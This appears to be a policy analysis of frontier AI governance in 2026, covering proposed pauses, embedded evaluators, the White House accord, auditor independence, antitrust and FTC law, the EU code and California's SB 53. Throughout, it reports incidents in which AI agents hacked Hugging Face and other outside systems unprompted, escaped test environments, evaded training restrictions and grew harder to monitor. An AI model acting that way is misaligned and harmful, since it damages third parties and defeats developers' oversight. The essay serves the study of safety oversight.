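In June 2026 Anthropic made a larger conditional offer. Its research institute had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that design and build their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company expected to slow or temporarily stop its own work if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic said that several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. They would also need to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Felstead contrasts this with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause and attracted tens of thousands of signatures. No developer paused, and Felstead suggests that none could be confident the others would follow.

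In July employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the phrase for his own plan in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want to halt training.

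His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't require it to slow down. Amodei argued that this step should come first because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also argued that because laws take time to pass, companies should voluntarily set standards together in the meantime.

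OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan and that Musk proposed no specific policy. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was more doubtful. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and said that Meta had delayed a model on its own. His doubt carries particular weight because Anthropic's June offer depends on the other developers near the frontier slowing down too.

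In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would show how much of his objection is about rivals rather than pausing itself.

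Amodei believes that companies also copy each other's good practices. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice to fit in. Altman's promise, made on the same day as Amodei's, is a good example of such copying, though the terms OpenAI announced two months later were less generous than Anthropic's.

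### The evaluators in place by December 2026

On October 15 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic staff can talk to them much like colleagues working on the same risks. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

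METR is the only evaluator with this level of access at Anthropic. Others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish. A middle group sees more than those reviewers and can publish without permission.

OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out its protocols, which cover matters such as conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. The company had published principles for outside assessors in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included time to fix problems before publication.

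| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; no customer data or legally privileged material, and usually no details of model architecture |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their training or controls | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they interview |
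| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception | Six weeks on site; approved models, documents and staff |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

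Altman had promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI's terms fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. She thought only two of the four could talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily deter someone who wants to report a problem. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

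Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. But the new arrangements give evaluators far more time than the three outside researchers who investigated the July attack had. They had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain its limits publicly, so readers can judge how much to trust a favorable report.

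Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the September White House accord and did not mention the pledge. By December he thought developers in general were giving less than the full access they had promised, because they had trade secrets to protect and found the process expensive and annoying.

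Anthropic's exclusions are narrower, and it has a reasonable explanation for excluding model architecture, because evaluators may also work for its competitors, as METR now does. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

These arrangements can help outsiders learn whether a developer follows its safety procedures. They are less suited to checking a joint slowdown. Rivals would need to know how fast each company's unreleased models were improving, but Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as commercially sensitive. They would also need evaluators for the whole slowdown, but Transluce's work at OpenAI lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months.

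### The pauses and what they cost

Developers did hold back some work in 2026, although none of them did so under a joint agreement.

| When | Developer | What it gave up | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run waited until August 28 | The July attack |
| August | Anthropic | Several weeks of its riskier training environments, and outside tests of cyber skills | Security incidents during its own tests |
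| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Further incidents involving its agents |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| By September | Meta | The original launch date of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns, according to Zuckerberg |

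The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India both reported OpenAI's September pause but disagreed about which incident prompted it. Reuters reported the shelved release, citing the Wall Street Journal.

These costs were real, but most of them are weak evidence of how careful each company is. Suppose that a pause costs any developer 5. A careless developer that has had no incident might expect to lose only 1 by carrying on, so it doesn't pause. After a public incident, it might expect to lose 10 from lawsuits, lost customers and a possible repeat, so it pauses just as a careful one would. A pause after an incident may therefore not work as a costly signal, which has to separate careful companies from careless ones. OpenAI had plenty to fear. California sued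 the company in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the July attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

A company's actions beyond the minimum are more informative. In September OpenAI had to stop the training run in which an agent had just evaded its restrictions. It also paused its other work with its most capable models, which it did not have to do, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is also better evidence than the August pause, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had the model. Still, a model that exceeds its instructions is a faulty product, and releasing it after the summer's events would have been commercially risky.

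By Zuckerberg's account, Meta's delay did not follow a public incident, so it could be a costly signal. But companies delay products for many reasons, and outsiders have only his word for why Meta delayed this one.

Outsiders may learn more from a company admitting evaluators than from a pause, because a company with something to hide risks more by letting in people who can publish what they find. That holds only if the company can't choose whom the evaluators interview or block what they write. Anthropic's commitment looks less like a reaction to the summer's events because METR had already reviewed several of its risk reports over the previous year. But Anthropic has also filed confidentially for a possible stock market listing, which gives it reasons both to look responsible and to keep growing.

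### Antitrust limits on a joint slowdown

Developers that agree to slow down together might break American law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a joint promise to stop developing and releasing models could look like a limit on output.

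He applies this to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, because there is no agreement. If the companies sign a pact, the risk is high. If each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, the risk is in between, since one company's failed test would still restrict the others' products.

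Antitrust law therefore conflicts with the features that would make a pledge credible. Duties to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for leaving early would help keep firms in a slowdown, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. An industry body that punished a member for breaking the slowdown would take the same legal risk.

Safety may not be an acceptable defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the business. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys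 general who can sue even if the federal government does not.

Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several respondents asked for protection for joint safety work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter companies from testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, even when the benefits were clear.

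He nevertheless opposes a general exemption because a few companies dominate much of the AI industry and could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. He thinks policymakers already have most of the tools they need. The two agencies could explain when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Congress could also require developers to stop at defined danger thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another.

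The events of 2026 partly support him. Each developer paused its own training and signed its own contracts with evaluators without needing an agreement with a rival. But separate decisions can't give a company the assurance that Anthropic asked for in June, that the others will stop too. New guidance would reduce but not remove the legal risk of a joint slowdown, because private plaintiffs could still sue. A statute would largely solve the problem, but in June Felstead saw no sign that one was imminent.

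## The 2026 White House accord and its first deadlines

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that the companies would police themselves. The accord has no legal force, but unlike the 2023 White House commitments, it provides for an external auditor.

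The signing followed several accidents at the companies. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

### Four layers of control

The accord runs to only 308 words by the count of AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary hostile to it. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Under it, each company should:

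- monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack into other systems
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and to get problems fixed
- partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls
- designate an independent committee of its board to hear from all of them and make sure that the company fixes what they find

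National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and listed companies already work this way. The idea is that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own controls and directors should hear bad news from someone other than management.

The internal team is useful only if executives have to act on its findings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord doesn't give the team any specific power, such as a right to delay a release.

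The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could make these broad promises more precise. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### What the accord leaves open

The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what an audit has to cover. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both claim to have kept the promise, even if one brought in researchers who spent months studying its models and the other hired a firm that spent a week confirming that the right documents existed.

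None of the four layers requires anyone to publish anything. The auditor reports to the board committee, so outsiders may learn only that an audit took place. The signers still say that the controls and audits will give their customers and the public confidence in the technology.

If the auditor finds a serious fault, the board committee must ensure that the company fixes it, but the accord sets no deadline. It also doesn't require the company to stop training, hold back the model or tell the government. A company could release a model with a known fault while still working on the fix.

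The accord also covers few companies. Eleven of the 16 companies behind the 2023 commitments have not signed it, including Amazon and Microsoft. It isn't clear whether the White House invited them, so their absence is weak evidence of how careful they are. xAI, which did not join the 2023 commitments, has signed. Crowell & Moring notes that the text refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models, and that far more companies deploy such models than train them.

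### The deadlines set in December

The accord had no deadlines until the government's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies on December 3. Trump had announced the task force in October. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force told AI developers to report incidents.

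This table combines the parts of the White House statement quoted by CNA with those quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

| Part of the accord | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls | December 31, 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
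| Internal team | Form the team | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to have the committee meet to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone will be able to see on January 1 which companies have announced a roadmap. Semafor noted that the accord is still nonbinding but thought the meeting "adds heft" to it, in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That assessment seems fair, because officials can at least ask why a company missed a date they set.

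The technical controls have no common deadline, because each company only has to announce its own timetable. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so an auditor hired in December may have little to test at first. If it helps write the standards, it will later be checking its own advice.

The standards are also internal, so a company can pass by writing undemanding ones. Responsible Care had a similar problem when auditors certified compliance with a code that required little beyond the law. The promise about the board committee is even weaker, because a company whose committee never meets could say it had aimed to hold a meeting.

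By early December, OpenAI had come closest to naming its auditors, since it presented its four embedded evaluators as meeting its obligations under the accord. Anthropic's arrangement with METR came from a promise it made before the accord. None of the other four signers appears to have named an auditor under the accord. There may also be disputes over whether groups like METR count, since the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator" but the December statement refers only to an auditor.

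### Auditors that companies choose and pay

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, under a headline that calls the gap a "giant loophole". Her own firm sells AI assurance services, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to go easy on the client, and it can do so without lying by choosing easier tests, accepting a narrower scope or describing a serious fault as minor.

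The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that were required to have their pollution audited but chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment there. Some factories stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the auditors' readings measured again.

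Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The new system changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much was due to payment and how much to the repeat measurements. The result also depended on a numerical limit, which AI auditors mostly lack.

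American law has a less drastic solution for financial audits. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let listed companies keep paying their auditors but put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring them. It also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the same client and set up a body to inspect audit firms. The AI accord also includes a board committee, but it does not say that the committee should appoint the auditor, and it does not define an independent director. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

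Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs the company's permission to see its models and talk to its staff. Few organizations have the skill to examine a frontier model. Those that do have some bargaining power, but the accord doesn't require companies to hire one of them.

The signers could fix some of this without a law by letting the board committee choose the auditor, publishing the auditor's name and terms, and explaining any decision to replace it.

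### When a broken promise is illegal

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge may also break the law if the pledge misled its customers. The main federal law for punishing broken promises to the public is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC can enforce it against most American companies. States have similar laws, and a company that sells shares may also face claims from investors it misled.

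Under a policy statement from 1983, the FTC has to show three things to prove deception:

- The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
- It was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or how they used it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A case usually ends in an order, often agreed in a settlement, that forbids further deception and may require regular outside assessments for 20 years. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek large penalties if the company later violates the order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also removed the FTC's main way of making companies repay their customers.

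Facebook's case is the best-known example. In 2011 the FTC charged the company with breaking several promises about privacy. Facebook had told users they could share information with friends only, but apps used by those friends could collect it too. It had also claimed to check the security of apps it labeled as verified, but according to the FTC, it didn't. Facebook settled without paying a fine and agreed to outside assessments of its privacy program every two years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order that came out of that settlement.

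The penalty was enormous, but it came nearly eight years after the first charges, and outside assessments during that time did not prevent the violations. Facebook chose PwC as its assessor. In 2017 PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, although Facebook had known since December 2015 that an app developer had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The same thing could happen with compulsory audits of AI companies if the companies choose their own auditors.

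A case based on the accord would be harder to win than the one against Facebook, because most of its promises are vague. Companies "should" have "robust" controls, and lawyers could argue for years about what makes a control robust. A specific claim is much riskier for a company. If a company announced that a named auditor had tested its controls in January, and the auditor had only read its policies, the FTC could compare the claim with the facts. The December promise to hire an auditor is therefore much easier to enforce than the stated aim of holding a meeting.

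The FTC would also have to show that the promise matters to customers' decisions. The signers made this easier by saying that the controls will give customers confidence, and a bank choosing an AI model may well care whether anyone has audited it. But deception law protects people from misleading claims rather than from dangerous models, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less or nothing at all.

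### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. AI Central reported that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier and concerned how the companies contained their AI agents and what they disclosed about incidents. It also reported that the FTC planned to demand testimony from executives at Anthropic and OpenAI and from METR, which had examined some of the incidents. These details are unconfirmed and date from early October, and an inquiry doesn't mean the FTC has found a violation.

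The inquiry doesn't require a broken promise, because Section 5 also bans unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC could try to apply this ban to an AI agent that breaks into other people's systems.

If the FTC questions METR, companies may become more cautious about what they show their evaluators. The nuclear operators' institute kept its findings confidential partly to avoid that problem. But an evaluator that may have to testify has a stronger reason not to overlook anything.

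Ferguson's two jobs could help or hinder enforcement. As a leader of the task force, he can ask a company why it missed a deadline, and as chairman of the FTC, he can open a case if the company misled the public. But he may be reluctant to accuse a company of breaking an accord that his own task force is promoting. Trump didn't seem to have the FTC in mind as the enforcer. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

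### A first step or a substitute for oversight

Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". Its text states that it may eventually make sense to codify the four steps in law. National Law Review reasonably argues for beginning with audits, because detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete and developers know things about their models that regulators don't. If the audits work, legislators will have a tested approach to copy.

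The accord doesn't say when it might make sense to codify the commitments in law, and Crowell & Moring observe that it doesn't support legislation now. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, called consensus on AI legislation "elusive". Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. If the administration regards the problem as solved, the accord may delay a law instead of preparing for one, as Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model would predict.

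AI Central argues that the companies promised only what they already do, and less than they had asked for earlier in September. The second criticism is fair for Anthropic and for OpenAI, which had called for mandatory national rules, but not for Meta, whose chief executive had doubted the need for a slowdown.

The first point is exaggerated. Seven of the 12 companies that SaferAI assessed scored zero for internal audit, and only six of the 12 have not signed the accord, so at least one signer had no internal audit in its framework. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports more cautiously that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously promised to.

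AI Central also suspects the signers of writing future rules that they can easily meet but smaller competitors can't. That could happen if Congress applied the four layers to every AI company, but Congress could instead limit them to developers of the most powerful models.

A more serious objection is that the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made this point to NPR, and said that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the danger. The accord's internal team and external auditor check whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. An honest audit could therefore find that every control works while the company takes a risk that the public would reject. The board committee doesn't solve this, because directors answer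 mainly to shareholders.

The accord could still help guard against carelessness, which seems to have played a large part in the incidents that led to it. A developer rarely wants its agents to break into another company, and a competent auditor might notice that a test environment is connected to the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators when they signed, so the accord is a better test of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. These four can meet the December deadline even if they keep their auditors' names and findings secret, but outsiders will be able to check more than before if the companies name capable auditors and let them publish.

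## AI safety codes with legal force in the European Union and US states

Signers of the White House accord decide how strict their own safety controls are, and no authority can fine them for breaking the accord itself. The European Union and several US states have passed frontier AI laws that public authorities can enforce. The EU's AI Act sets general duties for developers and lets them show compliance by following a voluntary code. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and a company that violates its own framework can now face a penalty.

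### The EU's voluntary code

Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required companies that offer a new general-purpose AI model in the EU to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the dangers they must address. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

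These duties leave much unspecified, such as how a developer should assess a risk. Independent experts therefore wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which involves less paperwork and gives them more legal certainty than other methods. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signers could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

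A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the Act and, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, show by other means that it does. Not signing therefore saves the company only the cost of whatever the code requires beyond the Act, whereas staying out of an ordinary pledge saves the whole cost of compliance. The company also gives up an easy way to prove that it complies with the Act.

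Because signers face less scrutiny, a company that plans to shirk would gain by signing. The code deters shirking only if the Commission checks whether signers follow it.

*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) reports that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 full signers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A few small companies that were on the list in April, such as Accexible, had disappeared without explanation.

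Meta is the best-known company to refuse to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. If the code does go beyond the Act, Meta could save some work by refusing to sign and still obey the law. But it must then decide for itself what the Act requires, and the Commission may disagree, so refusing does little to reduce its legal uncertainty.

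xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement quoted by The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the company said that the Act and the code partly promoted safety, but that their other requirements harmed innovation and the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". xAI has one of the weaker safety frameworks, so it is telling that it found the safety chapter easier to accept than the rules on copyright. It still has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

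### The Commission's first requests

Developers had these duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, that is 600 million euros. In extreme cases the Commission can also have a model withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

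Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026) that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its owner could prove compliance might hurt more than a fine.

In late August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers about security, external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in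 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then.

AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, confirmed in October that the office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, although both had signed the code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

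On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any case could depend on whether the Act applies, because the incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources made a different argument, that the companies may have failed to assess risks properly during internal research.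 If the lawyers are right, the Act would not penalize a developer for being careless with a new model before putting it on the market.

The law may already have had a small effect. Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The enforcement powers were due to begin within days, which gave the companies a reason to be forthcoming. However, they may have informed the Commission anyway, since both also published the incidents.

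### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The AGORA archive of AI laws has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

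A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life

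The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, external assessment and the security of model weights. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance and protects employees who report dangers or violations.

If a large developer breaks its own framework, only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Even for the smallest of these companies, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. If a developer would lose $10 million by delaying a release for a week to finish its safety tests, a single fine would not make waiting cheaper, even if the company were certain to be caught. The publicity of a lawsuit, and the internal documents the state could obtain through one, are probably stronger deterrents.

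The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a "catastrophic risk", one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model's deception of its developer to subvert the developer's controls counts only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An AI agent could break into another company's systems without meeting any of these tests, so a developer might not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

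### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law with its recent release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the framework required safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place before the release.

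OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

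One weakness in OpenAI's defense is that if a company can settle what its framework means in a document published on release day, it can adjust the promise to fit the product. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Still, OpenAI may have meant the rule narrowly all along, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

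SB 53 lets the attorney general ask a court to decide what the framework required. Under a voluntary pledge, the dispute would have ended without a ruling, as it did when British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

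By the end of September, California had responded to the summer's incidents by opening a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaing OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents and doesn't mention SB 53. OpenAI told CBS News (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards.

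Other states put pressure on OpenAI too. In a letter of August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that OpenAI had not confirmed that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, counts 15 states in the Iowa-led coalition, including Alabama, Arkansas, Texas and Utah. A company that satisfies California's law can therefore still face questions elsewhere.

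### New York, Illinois and the auditor laws

Later state laws fill some of the gaps in SB 53.

| Law | Starting date | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 2028 for audits | An independent audit every year |
| California, AB 1405 | January 1, 2029, for registration | Compulsory registration and independence rules for AI auditors |
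| California, SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | An optional state credential for auditors that meet a higher standard |

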